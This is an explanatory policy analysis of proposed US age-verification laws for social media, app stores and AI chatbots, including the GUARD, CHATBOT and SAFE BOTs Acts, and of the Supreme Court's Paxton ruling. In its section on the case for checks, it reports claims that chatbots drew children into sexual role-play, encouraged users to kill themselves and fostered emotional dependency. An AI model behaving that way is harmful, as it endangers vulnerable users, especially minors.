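The bill's audit requirement could add to the pressure. Each year an independent auditor would assess how likely minors are to use the platform and count the users whom the company knows to be minors. The company would have to publish the count. If a platform popular in high schools reported only a few thousand known minors, the FTC and state attorneys general would have good reason to ask why it had not found more. The FTC could sue for civil penalties, and the states could sue for damages for their residents.

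### A platform decides whom to check

To illustrate the choice, suppose a photo-sharing company has 10 million American users. One million have given birthdates that make them under 17, and the other 9 million claim to be 17 or older. Of those 9 million, 450,000 are actually under 17.

The company's software infers age from activity and flags 600,000 of the 9 million accounts as probably belonging to minors. It is right about 360,000 of them and wrong about 240,000.

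| Policy | People who may have to prove their age | Minors still treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the birthdates | None | 450,000 |
| Give everyone the minors' settings | None | None, as far as settings go |
| Infer age and let people appeal | Up to 600,000 | 90,000 |
| Check everyone who claims to be 17 or older | 9 million | None, if the check never fails |

Trusting the birthdates is the cheapest policy but carries the most legal risk, because the company's own software could have identified 360,000 of the minors that policy missed. Lawyers for a state attorney general would ask for the software's results early in a case.

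A company that gave everyone the minors' settings would avoid the question of age for most purposes, and civil liberties groups might well prefer that. But adults would then have strict limits on messages and recommendations by default, which would probably reduce the time they spend on the service and the advertising it can sell. The company would have to give up alcohol advertising entirely or risk showing it to minors. It would still have to offer parental tools, which work only when it knows which accounts belong to children. The June text also requires it to inform the parents of known minors about the safeguards and seek their verifiable consent, though reasonable efforts of the kind COPPA expects would be enough.

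The remaining options are inference and a universal check. Moving from inference to a universal check would mean checking another 8.4 million people to find the remaining 90,000 minors, or about 93 people for each minor found. Some of those people would leave. The legal benefit would also be small, because the minors the software missed are mostly those whose activity reveals least about their age, so a court would be least likely to think the company should have known about them.

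This company would probably choose inference, and so would most large platforms with years of data about their users. A new company might not be able to, because it has almost no data about its users, and several duties in the June text extend to visitors without accounts. In that case, it would have to either give everyone the minors' settings or pay for age checks.

An established company could also do more than its duties require out of caution. No court has yet interpreted this definition in this setting, and the House bill does not require the FTC to publish guidance on it. If penalties are large enough, a company may decide to collect 9 million selfies to be certain, even though section 220 excuses it from collecting them.

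The definition also applies beyond social media. COPPA 2.0, in the same package, replaces actual knowledge with "should have known" in at least some cases and extends privacy protections to teenagers. It covers online services in general, including AI companies that the Kids Online Safety Act leaves out. According to Bernard, it too specifies that it does not imply an age verification requirement. But it raises the upper age limit for a "child" to include 13-year-olds. A company could therefore have to distinguish users at 14 for privacy, at 17 for safety settings and at 18 for pornography. EFF reasonably complains that different parts of the bill push services towards different age checks with different standards.

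### What changes if app stores send an age signal

The June 2026 offer would have combined the Kids Online Safety Act with "age verification requirements". If those came from the App Store Accountability Act, the argument over section 220 would matter much less. The photo-sharing company would know from the store's age signal which of its app users were minors, whether it wanted to or not, and all the duties in the Kids Online Safety Act would then apply.

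The app store bill identifies minors but does not require safety features for them, while the Kids Online Safety Act requires those features without making anyone establish ages. A package with both would bring about most of what critics of the Kids Online Safety Act fear, which is that adults would have to prove their age before using social media, even though that act would still include language disclaiming that requirement.

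Both versions of the Kids Online Safety Act protect people under 17, but Senator Lee's app store bill puts 16- and 17-year-olds in a single age band. A platform that received that signal could not tell whether the user was entitled to protection, so it would have to treat 17-year-olds as minors or ask for their exact age. The House's app store bill avoids this problem by giving 17-year-olds their own band. Neither bill divides its bands at 14, where COPPA 2.0 would need a division. People who use only the platform's website would send no signal, so the company would still have to decide what it should have known about their ages.

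### The Senate's version

Blackburn's office specified the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act when it described the June 2026 offer. That version differs from the House bill mainly in its duty of care. Platforms would have to "exercise reasonable care" in creating any design feature, so as to prevent and mitigate listed harms to minors. The list includes the four harms in the House bill and adds eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour. It also covers compulsive use, and depression and anxiety related to compulsive use if the symptoms are clinically diagnosable.

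The U.S. Senate's *KOSA 2025* (2025), as introduced, defines design features to include infinite scrolling, automatic playback, notifications, rewards for time spent, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance. Under the Senate bill, a platform that knew its beauty filters were contributing to eating disorders among teenage girls would have to take reasonable steps in response. The House bill would not require this, because its list of harms does not include eating disorders. The House bill also states that its rules on harms do not impose a duty of care.

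House negotiators removed the duty because they feared it would encourage platforms to censor lawful speech, according to Zweifel-Keegan. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same objection to the Senate bill and added that it would create new privacy risks, Liu reports. The Senate sponsors consider the duty central to the bill. They argue in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, that the Senate has repeatedly shown bipartisan support for a version that contains it.

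The Senate bill also covers more services. It applies to online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use, while the House bill's definition might exclude some of them.

The two bills treat age verification almost identically. According to the Congressional Research Service, which quotes the same phrase for both, neither requires platforms to "implement an age gating or age verification functionality". The "age verification requirements" in the June 2026 offer therefore had to come from another bill, because the version of the Kids Online Safety Act that Blackburn wanted expressly has none. Her office's description also implies this by listing the requirements separately.

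However, the duty of care adds another reason to check ages. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the duty concerns how a platform designs its features, and a company could meet it without knowing anyone's age by making those features safer for everyone. If the company instead removed infinite scrolling only for minors, it would have to tell which users are minors. A company that makes money from long sessions would much prefer to keep the feature for adults. EFF opposed the Senate bill in August partly because it would encourage "more age verification".

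Two provisions might reduce the pressure. First, the FTC would have to publish guidance on the knowledge standard, with examples and best practices, so a company could learn whether inference from behaviour was enough. The bill as introduced gave the FTC 18 months to issue this guidance and companies 18 months to comply, so the guidance could arrive as late as the day the duties began. Second, under the same version, only the FTC could enforce the duty of care and state attorneys general could not sue over it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1748*. LegisLetter also reports that federal agencies would have a year to study age verification.

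### The committee votes of 5 August

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a substitute text of the Kids Online Safety Act from Blackburn by voice vote on 5 August 2026. It also approved three bills on AI products alongside it. One of them, the CHATBOT Act, would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open a chatbot account. The App Store Accountability Act was not on the agenda.

The Senate Commerce Committee says its members voted 15-13 along party lines for the Senate's SCREEN Act. The committee lacked a quorum, so it has to vote again. Cruz had called the bill "substantially similar" to the one that passed the House with bipartisan support. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said she could not support the SCREEN Act "as written today", Broadband Breakfast reports.

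Democrats in the House accepted age checks for pornography sites when the checks came with privacy rules, safety settings and protection for stronger state laws, but every Democrat on the Senate committee voted against a similar measure on its own. Some may have objected only to details of the Senate text, but the result suggests that a much broader mandate, such as the App Store Accountability Act, would need to come with something Democrats wanted, which was the logic of the June 2026 offer.

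The Kids Online Safety Act was the obvious candidate, but the two chambers still disagreed about it. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that they planned to negotiate a compromise in the autumn. The main obstacle was the duty of care. Both chambers had already agreed that the act should not require age verification.

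## Age checks for AI chatbots

Age checks for AI products were the least settled part of the June 2026 offer. On 8 June, advocates asked White House officials to add the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots and require every user to prove they are an adult. No public record shows that the White House agreed. Its own AI proposal, from March, was much milder, and two of the main alternatives to the GUARD Act in Congress require no age check.

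### What the White House proposed in March

The White House (2026) framework, published on 20 March, asked Congress to require age assurance from AI services and platforms that minors are likely to use. It wanted the requirements to be "commercially reasonable" and "privacy protective", and gave parental attestation as an example.

Parental attestation requires no evidence of the child's age. Biometric Update's *Age assurance a baseline requirement for AI in new White House framework* connects the term with Apple's declared age range, the system that now sends age bands to developers in Texas. A teenager can get around attestation, as she can an age entered at set-up, by opening her own account and claiming to be an adult. A verification rule would require the AI company to ask her for proof.

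Rescorla and colleagues still expect attestation, through a parent's consent or declaration, to be the most practical option in many cases, because so few young teenagers have identity documents.

The rest of the wording also suggests light checks. "Commercially reasonable" lets a company consider cost, and "privacy protective" is hard to reconcile with collecting passports. The framework calls for parental controls over screen time, content and privacy settings, and for features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, but it does not propose closing any AI product to minors.

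The framework covers more products than the GUARD Act's current text, which requires age checks only for companion chatbots. A law on the White House's terms would also cover general assistants and homework tools. Many more companies would have to establish their users' ages, but they could accept a parent's statement.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with 19 co-sponsors from both parties, including Blackburn and Lee. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's text, and its chairman, Chuck Grassley, reported the new version to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* gives a vote of 22 to 0 for a Senate bill restricting children's use of chatbots, which was apparently the committee's vote on the GUARD Act. The bill appears not to have become law by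 early December.

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints the old and new versions of the bill together. Hawley's original version covered almost every chatbot. Users would have needed an account, and companies would have had to verify every account holder's age, even if a student only wanted to ask a general assistant about photosynthesis. The bill would have barred minors only from "AI companions", but it defined these so loosely that EFF expected ChatGPT to count as one.

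The new version keeps a broad definition of a chatbot but limits accounts and age checks to companions. A chatbot is a service or application that accepts open-ended input, adapts its output to the context and generates responses that nobody has fully determined in advance. It is an AI companion if it simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user" and does at least one of these things:

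- persistently responds in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to them
- engages in interactions that involve emotional disclosures from the user
- keeps up a persistent identity, persona or character and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

The test about emotional disclosures is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what the user says. A company has to check ages before the first conversation, but it may not find out until several conversations later that its product is acting as a companion for that user.

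#### How the checks would work

The act would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account, and it could restore an account only after verifying that its owner was an adult. It would have to check new users when they signed up. The company would only need to determine whether each user was a minor or an adult, so it would not need a name or birthdate.

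The company would have to establish "with reasonable certainty" whether a user is an adult. It could accept a government ID or another form of ID backed by authentic documents. It could also rely on age information from the user's bank, card, operating system or app store account, if that information originally came from verified identification, or use any other commercially reasonable method. A tick box or typed birthdate would not be enough by itself, nor would sharing a device or internet address with an adult.

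The condition about identification matters if Congress also passes the App Store Accountability Act. Under the House version of that bill, app stores could check most adults with face estimation, but an age signal based on a selfie would not meet the GUARD Act's condition for app store information. An AI companion company could argue that the signal counts as another commercially reasonable method, but it would risk a court disagreeing. Adults might therefore have to prove their age more than once even if both bills passed.

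Companies would also have to re-verify accounts "periodically", but the bill sets no interval. An adult can't become a minor, so a second check can only catch an error in the first or an account that someone else has taken over. The US attorney general could write regulations, but the committee added a ban on any that impose requirements the act does not expressly authorise.

The company and any verification contractor would have to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary to verify age or maintain compliance. Neither could share the data with "any other entity". A court would probably still let a contractor tell the chatbot company the result of a check, because the bill expressly allows companies to hire contractors, though a literal reading might forbid it. Companies could not hire contractors based in or closely affiliated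 with a "covered nation", a statutory category that includes China and Russia.

#### The ban and the penalties

A company that determines a user is a minor must block that user from every AI companion it offers, and parents cannot make an exception. A 17-year-old with severe social anxiety who uses a companion app to rehearse conversations would lose access even if her parents and therapist approved.

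The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original. If a court counted each unchecked account separately, 1,000 accounts could cost a company $250 million. The US attorney general could seek these penalties, while state attorneys general could ask only for injunctions.

The bill also creates two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. One is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or gives them certain sexual material. The other concerns chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, self-injury or violence. Both apply to all chatbots, not only companions. A general assistant might therefore need no age check under the civil rules, but its company might still want one before offering adults an erotic mode.

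Every chatbot would also have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The committee removed a requirement that chatbots repeat every 30 minutes that they are not human.

The GUARD Act leaves in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the Act does. That clause conflicts with the subject-matter preemption that Blackburn's office described, so adding the bill to the June package would have required rewriting the clause or narrowing the preemption.

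### Two bills that leave out age checks

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would give the decision to parents. Republicans Ted Cruz and John Curtis and Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff introduced it on 28 April, and the Commerce Committee approved it in August. Committee staff wanted a law that would survive First Amendment challenges, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Staff also said that AI companies had seen the bill and that the committee expected to edit it.

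As introduced, the bill would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. A teenager aged 13 to 17 would need a parent's verifiable consent to open any account. With a family account, the parent could read every conversation, limit the teenager's time on the chatbot, turn off payments and notifications, and decide how long the chatbot kept personal details. If the parent consented but didn't set up a family account, the company would have to lock the teenager's time, notification and payment settings at their most protective level.

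Companies would have to close existing accounts that they knew belonged to minors unless a parent had taken these steps. They would then delete the data, though families would have 90 days to ask for a copy.

All this depends on the company knowing that the user is a minor. The bill uses the same knowledge standard as the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, so a company can be treated as knowing this if the circumstances implied it. The CHATBOT Act also says that companies need not verify ages or collect new data about age, and need not ask for government ID to obtain a parent's consent.

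A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 could therefore open an account without her mother's consent. If she then asked for help with her tenth-grade homework every evening, the company would have trouble denying that it knew she was a minor. People often tell chatbots about their lives, so this standard may put more pressure on an AI company than on a photo-sharing site. The standard also gives the company a reason to search private conversations for signs of age.

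The bill has two other gaps. It requires a parent's consent only when a teenager creates an account or profile, so the requirement doesn't seem to apply to chatbots that people can use without logging in. And the bill covers only services whose primary function is providing a chatbot, which probably excludes a chatbot inside a social network or messaging app.

The SAFE BOTs Act, Title IV of the U.S. House of Representatives' *KIDS Act* (2026), requires less of companies. It protects users under 17 if the provider knows or should have known their age. The chatbot must tell these users at the start that it is an AI system, and again if they ask. It must give them contact details for a crisis hotline if they bring up suicide, and must not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. Providers also need policies to make the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of uninterrupted use, and policies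 on sexual exploitation and the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

Unlike the KIDS Act's rules for social media, this title has no clause of its own saying that it doesn't require age verification, but the act's general rule against making companies collect new data about age still applies. A provider also has little reason to check ages, because it can give these notices, including the hotline number, to everyone at little expense. A ban on minors does make age checks necessary, because a company that applied the ban to everyone would lose its business.

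### Blackburn's draft and the June offer

Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft is stricter than either of those bills and covers more than the current GUARD Act. Its Title V is a version of the GUARD Act that defines a chatbot in the same words as Hawley's original bill. The draft dates from March, before the Judiciary Committee narrowed that bill.

Companies would have to verify the ages of new and existing chatbot users by government ID or another "reasonable" method and keep reviewing verified accounts, according to Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. MeriTalk mentions only government ID. *AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026), a commentary from the think tank ITIF, confirms that the checks would apply to all chatbots, while the ban on minors would apply only to companion chatbots.

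The draft also has a separate duty of care, which would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms to users of any age. That duty doesn't mention age checks, but a developer that knew a user was 14 would probably have to foresee more dangers than one that didn't know her age.

The draft suggests another reading of the June offer, in which the "age verification requirements" are the checks on chatbots. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that Blackburn had been working on the draft with the White House. The draft contains the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and the GUARD title, which match the three things her office listed in June. Its table of contents includes no app store bill.

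The 8 June meeting is evidence against this. Officials raised Lee's app store bill, and the advocates asked for the GUARD Act, which they probably would not have done if the officials had presented it as part of the package. The app store bill remains the better guess. But Blackburn and Lee both co-sponsor the GUARD Act, so neither was likely to resist adding it.

| | Revised GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act, as introduced | SAFE BOTs Act | Blackburn's draft |
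|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Every user of an AI companion | Nobody | Nobody | Every chatbot user |
| Accepted evidence | ID, records based on ID, or another method giving reasonable certainty | None needed | None needed | ID or another "reasonable" method |
| Repeat checks | Yes, at no fixed interval | No | No | Yes |
| Rule for minors | No companions for under-18s | Family account under 13; parent's consent from 13 to 17 | Notices and safety policies for under-17s | No companions for under-18s |
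| Enforcement | Civil penalties and criminal fines of up to $250,000 | FTC penalties; states can sue for damages | The KIDS Act's general enforcement rules | Criminal fines of up to $100,000 |

The figure for Blackburn's draft comes from Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), which describes fines for chatbots that draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide or violence.

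The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), from Senator Jon Husted, counts software with a primarily educational purpose, including tutoring, as a "companion AI chatbot", subject to some exclusions. Cruz's CHATBOT Act exempts educational products, so an algebra tutor could be a companion chatbot under Husted's bill but fall outside Cruz's definition of a chatbot. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which Curtis and Schiff introduced in June, defines an "age signal" and would require some AI providers to build in child safety features and parental settings and undergo independent audits.

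### Three products under the four texts

Suppose three companies offer chatbots to the public. The first runs a general assistant that answers questions and writes text. The second runs an app whose users design an AI boyfriend or girlfriend and talk to it every day. The third is a shoe shop with a customer-service bot on its website.

| | Revised GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act | SAFE BOTs Act | Blackburn's draft |
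|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | No check, unless it counts as a companion | No check; known minors need a parent's involvement | No check; notices for known minors | Check for every user |
| Companion app | Check for every user; no minors | Same as the assistant | Same as the assistant | Check for every user; no minors |
| Shop's bot | No check | Outside the bill | Outside the bill | No check if it can discuss only the shop's business |

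The companion app clearly meets the GUARD Act's definition because it keeps up a character and expresses affection, either of which is enough. A 15-year-old could not use it under the GUARD Act or Blackburn's draft. She could use it with a parent's consent under the CHATBOT Act, and without anyone's permission under the SAFE BOTs Act.

A general assistant is much harder to classify under the revised GUARD Act. Suppose a woman tells it about her divorce, it replies sympathetically, and a week later it uses its memory feature to ask how she is. The company would call this ordinary politeness in a tool for answering questions, but the attorney general could call it a simulated emotional interaction in which the user made emotional disclosures. A judge might well agree with the company, because the assistant has no persona and never professes affection. But with penalties of up to $250,000 per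 violation, the company's lawyers may not want to test the question in court.

The company could verify all its users, which would undo much of what the committee achieved by narrowing the bill. It could also make the assistant colder and remove its memory, or put a warmer mode behind an age check and leave the plain assistant open. The last option seems the most sensible, but it works only if the plain version reliably avoids acting like a companion when a lonely user wants one. The assistant illustrates a problem EFF has raised, that the revision leaves important definitions unclear while sharply raising the penalties for getting them wrong.

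The GUARD Act excludes a service only if its replies are limited to the context and it is "unable to respond" on topics outside a narrow purpose. If the shop builds its bot on a general-purpose model, a determined customer may be able to get a poem about Napoleon out of it, which arguably makes it a chatbot under the act. The consequences would be minor, because the bot still isn't a companion. The shop would have to open each conversation with the required notices, including one saying that the bot does not offer medical services.

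Blackburn's draft has the same exclusion, but the consequences of falling outside it are much greater. If the bot fell outside it, shoppers would probably have to prove their age before asking about a delivery. The other two bills avoid this. The CHATBOT Act exempts customer service and other narrow purposes, as well as services that provide a chatbot only as a sideline. The SAFE BOTs Act does not treat a business as a chatbot provider merely because its site has an incidental chat function.

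### Developer interfaces and models on a user's own computer

The four texts are based on the assumption that a company stands between the user and the model, but often more than one does. Many chatbots run on a model that another company supplies through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply. If a small studio builds a companion app this way, the bills differ on which company must check users' ages.

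The revised GUARD Act places the duty to check ages on whoever makes the chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". If a studio builds a chatbot on another company's model, the duty falls on the studio. The model supplier probably has no such duty, because it sells to developers and doesn't deal with the users. The original version also covered anyone who "owns" or "operates" the chatbot, which might have made the supplier responsible too. The revision puts the duty on the company that can carry out the checks, although a two-person studio is less able than a large AI company to pay for them or for a $250,000 penalty. The SAFE BOTs Act reaches a similar result by covering businesses that provide a chatbot "directly to a consumer".

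The rule may not protect a minor who is both the developer and the user. A 16-year-old who can write a short program and has a payment card could open a developer account, instruct the model to act as her boyfriend and talk to it through her own program. The GUARD Act probably wouldn't treat the supplier as having made a companion available to her, because the supplier offered a model with no persona and she turned it into a companion. Model suppliers could close this gap by admitting only adults to their developer interfaces, but the act doesn't clearly require them to.

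Age checks are harder still to apply to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A user can load the weights into a free chat program and talk to the model without an internet connection. Nobody operates a server, keeps accounts or sees the conversations.

The GUARD Act defines a chatbot as an interactive computer service or a "software application". A file of model weights is arguably neither, but the chat program that runs it is a software application. If the program comes with a romantic character, its publisher may be offering an AI companion. The publisher would then have to require accounts, verify each user's age and check it again later, which means adding a server to a program designed to run without one. Volunteers who maintain a free program would more likely remove the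 character or stop distributing the program in the United States. Users could still write their own character in a few sentences, and copies already downloaded would keep working.

The CHATBOT Act would have almost no effect on offline programs, because its rules depend on what a company knows about its users, and the publisher of an offline program knows nothing about them. The SAFE BOTs Act covers only people "engaged in the business" of providing chatbots, which seems to exclude volunteers.

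This limits what a ban can achieve and could leave some teenagers worse off. Most will not bother to install a model on their own computer, but those attached enough to a companion to do so are among the people the ban is meant to protect. The model they install may have no crisis notices or safety filters.

### What companies had already started

Some AI companies introduced age limits and checks without waiting for Congress. Character.AI, which runs a companion app, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s and add age checks to enforce the rule. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its software uses an account's details and activity to infer whether the user is probably under 18, and gives those users a more restricted version. Adults misclassified as minors can appeal with a selfie or an identity document. Anthropic has required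 users of its Claude app to be at least 18.

This kind of age prediction suits the CHATBOT Act and the SAFE BOTs Act because it uses data the company already has. But it also makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know a user was a minor.

Predicting age from a user's activity would not be enough for a companion app under the GUARD Act. The bill requires verification when someone creates an account, before there is any activity to analyse, so every new user would have to offer some other evidence. A company could perhaps use prediction for the periodic re-checks, if a court accepted that it gave reasonable certainty. Adults would then have to provide other evidence only when they signed up.

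### The case for checks

A Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion and more than half used one regularly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act*. Blackburn writes in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* that chatbots have drawn children into sexual role-play and encouraged users to kill themselves. Schiff makes a similar argument in Office of Senator Curtis' *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use* and adds emotional dependency to the harms.

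Emotional dependency is the best argument for checking ages at companion apps specifically. A company can try to filter out sexual content or advice on self-harm for everyone, but it can't do the same with attachment, which is what adult customers pay for. If lawmakers decide that a 14-year-old should not have a simulated boyfriend who is always available and never disagrees, the company has to know its users' ages.

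The survey shows how many teenagers are exposed to companions, but not how many come to harm. Congress's own bills leave that question open. The KIDS Act orders a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health, including loneliness, social skills and self-harm. The CHATBOT Act commissions research on how chatbots affect young people's relationships. ITIF argues that teenagers already use companions to get help with schoolwork, practise social skills and find support without being judged, and that a ban would remove these benefits without identifying the actual harms. It also predicts that American firms would stop developing companions suited to children and leave the market to foreign competitors.

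Neither side has enough evidence to settle the matter, but the uncertainty slightly favours the milder bills, because lawmakers can tighten a consent rule later if the studies find serious harm. A total ban would leave few American minors using AI companions legally, so researchers would struggle to learn whether a safer version helped minors.

### Privacy and anonymous use

Age checks raise a greater privacy problem for chatbots than for most websites because of what people type into chatbots. A pornography site's records show which videos a user watched, while a companion app's may show that he is thinking of leaving his wife, drinks before work or once considered suicide. ITIF warns that users may fear having such conversations linked to their real identity, and that many will avoid useful AI tools if they must first hand over personal data, especially when a tool may have ties to a foreign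 government.

The revised GUARD Act reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Companies need to learn only that a user is an adult, and the act bans them from sharing verification data. But it also requires every user of a companion chatbot to have an account, which links their conversations over months even if the account is under a false name. Companies may keep verification data for as long as they reasonably need it to comply, and possible re-checks and large penalties give them a reason to keep it. If a company holds a copy of a user's driving licence and a year of their conversations, someone could connect the two through a hack or a court order.

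EFF objects that the checks would rely on sensitive personal or financial information and would burden families as well as individuals. It gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. Under the GUARD Act, the parent could face an age check, and if the storyteller counts as a companion, the child could not use it.

The consent model protects adults' anonymity much better, but it gives teenagers less privacy. A parent with a family account under the CHATBOT Act can read everything a 17-year-old writes. That may be a reasonable safeguard for most families, or at least one that the teenager knows about. But it could be dangerous for a teenager who asks a chatbot what to do about a violent father, and the bill as introduced has no exception for such cases.

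## The Supreme Court's ruling on adult sites and its limits

On 27 June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Texas's age verification law for pornography sites 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. The Court's reasoning depends on minors having no right to see that material. Most of what people find in app stores, on social media and in conversations with chatbots is lawful for minors, so the other federal proposals need a different legal argument.

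### The Texas law and the three tests

The 2023 Texas law, H.B. 1181, applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their material is obscene by a standard adapted to minors. These sites must verify that each visitor is an adult, using government identification or data such as employment or mortgage records. A site that knowingly breaks the law risks penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors access the material as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws.

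A trade association for the pornography industry, several site operators and a performer sued. They argued that the law obstructs adults' access to material they have a right to see. Three courts each applied a different test to the age check.

| Test | What the government must show | Who applied it to the Texas law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest | The district court, which blocked the age check |
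| Intermediate scrutiny | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | The Supreme Court, which upheld it |
| Rational basis | Some conceivable set of facts would make the law reasonable | The Fifth Circuit, which also upheld it |

The district court thought Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. It also ruled against a requirement that sites display health warnings, but that part of the case never reached the Supreme Court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*.

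### Why the majority chose the middle test

Writing for the majority, Justice Clarence Thomas relied on two older rulings. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court held that a state may not ban material for adults just because it is unsuitable for children. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court let states keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults may see it.

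The deciding argument in Thomas's opinion was that if a state may keep minors away from this material, it may use ordinary means to do so, including asking for proof of age. Texas also requires proof of age for alcohol, tobacco, tattoos and lottery tickets. On this view, adults' right to see the material does not include a right to see it without first proving their age. The law therefore directly regulates only access without proof of age, which the First Amendment does not protect. The burden on adults who do prove their age is an "incidental" side effect.

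The Court applies intermediate scrutiny to incidental burdens on speech. Thomas modeled his reasoning on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The law against destroying draft cards applied whether or not the person was making a political point, so the Court treated its effect on protest as incidental.

Thomas also had a practical reason to avoid strict scrutiny. By his count, the Court had only once upheld a law under First Amendment strict scrutiny. Applying that test here would have threatened most states' requirements that shops check customers' ages before selling pornography, and nobody had seriously challenged those requirements since *Ginsberg*.

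The law easily survived intermediate scrutiny, which did not require Texas to show that filtering software would work less well. Texas could also leave out search engines and most social networks, even though minors find pornography there too. Thomas gave little weight to privacy, writing that sites and verification companies have "every incentive" to reassure their users.

### How the Court dealt with *Reno* and *Ashcroft*

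The Court had applied strict scrutiny in two earlier internet cases, which seemed to require it for the Texas law too. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Court struck down parts of a federal law that made it a crime to send minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), it kept on hold a second federal law, which covered commercial websites and defined the forbidden material much as Texas does. Both federal laws gave websites a defence if they checked ages.

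Thomas treated both laws as bans on speech between adults. He wrote that the defence was illusory in 1997 because websites often had no effective way to exclude minors without excluding adults too. Under the law in *Ashcroft*, prosecutors could charge a site that had checked every visitor, and the site had to prove its defence at trial, whereas Texas has to prove that a site failed to check. Thomas added that nobody in *Ashcroft* had disputed the choice of test, and that its facts dated from 1999, when only two in five American households had internet access. By 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

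His distinction works well for *Reno*, which involved a much wider range of speech and poorer technology. It is less convincing for *Ashcroft*, because the law in that case gave sites that checked ages a complete defence. As the dissent pointed out, the question of who must prove that a site checked ages matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### The dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that minors have no right to this material and that Texas has a compelling interest in keeping it from them. But she thought the law required strict scrutiny because it burdens adults' access to speech that the Constitution protects for them, and picks out that speech by its content.

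In her dissent, Kagan called the majority's argument circular. The Court was supposed to decide how closely to examine the burden of proving one's age, but Thomas had defined adults' right so that it already included that burden. She also rejected the comparison with *O'Brien*, because a law about draft cards regulates conduct that occasionally carries a message, while the Texas law regulates only speech. She thought showing identification to a website was riskier than showing it at the door of a club, because the site's operator might sell the information, lose it to hackers or have to hand it over in court.

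The charge of circularity is fair. Thomas's best answer is the long history of age checks in shops, but a shop assistant who glances at a licence usually keeps no record. FIRE, a free speech group, also objects in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the Court created a new category of "partially protected speech" and appeared to be working towards a particular result.

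The two sides disagreed more about the test than about the outcome, because Kagan thought the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny. She would have required Texas to use a less intrusive method if one worked equally well. If face estimation kept out as many minors as identity documents did and revealed less about adults, Texas would have to accept it under her approach. The majority did not decide whether the law permits face scans, because the answer made no difference under its test.

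### Material that minors may lawfully see

Thomas reasoned that because a state may bar minors from buying pornography, it may require proof of age to enforce that bar. A state can therefore make a shop check the ages of customers buying pornographic magazines. But it has no general power to stop minors from buying newspapers, so *Free Speech Coalition* gives it no basis for requiring proof of age from every newspaper buyer.

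Thomas acknowledged this limit in a footnote. He accepted Kagan's point that a burden on "fully protected speech" receives the same scrutiny as a ban, and said the difference between the two matters only where speech has partial protection.

The main precedent on speech that minors may see is *Brown*, the 2011 case on violent video games. The Court struck down California's ban on selling these games to minors, even though parents could still buy them for their children. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined Thomas's opinion in June 2025, seemed to think this line of cases still applied. In August 2025 he wrote that Mississippi's law on minors' use of social media would "likely violate" the First Amendment under the Court's precedents, but he voted to let the state enforce the law during the litigation.

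States can still argue for intermediate scrutiny on another ground, because the Court applies that test to content-neutral laws, which apply regardless of what the speech is about. A state might say that it is regulating contracts with children, or the design of an app, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to enforce such a rule. Thomas's examples of tattoos and alcohol support that argument. But age checks for tattoos and alcohol don't keep anyone out of a library, whereas a person who can't accept a platform's terms usually can't speak on it.

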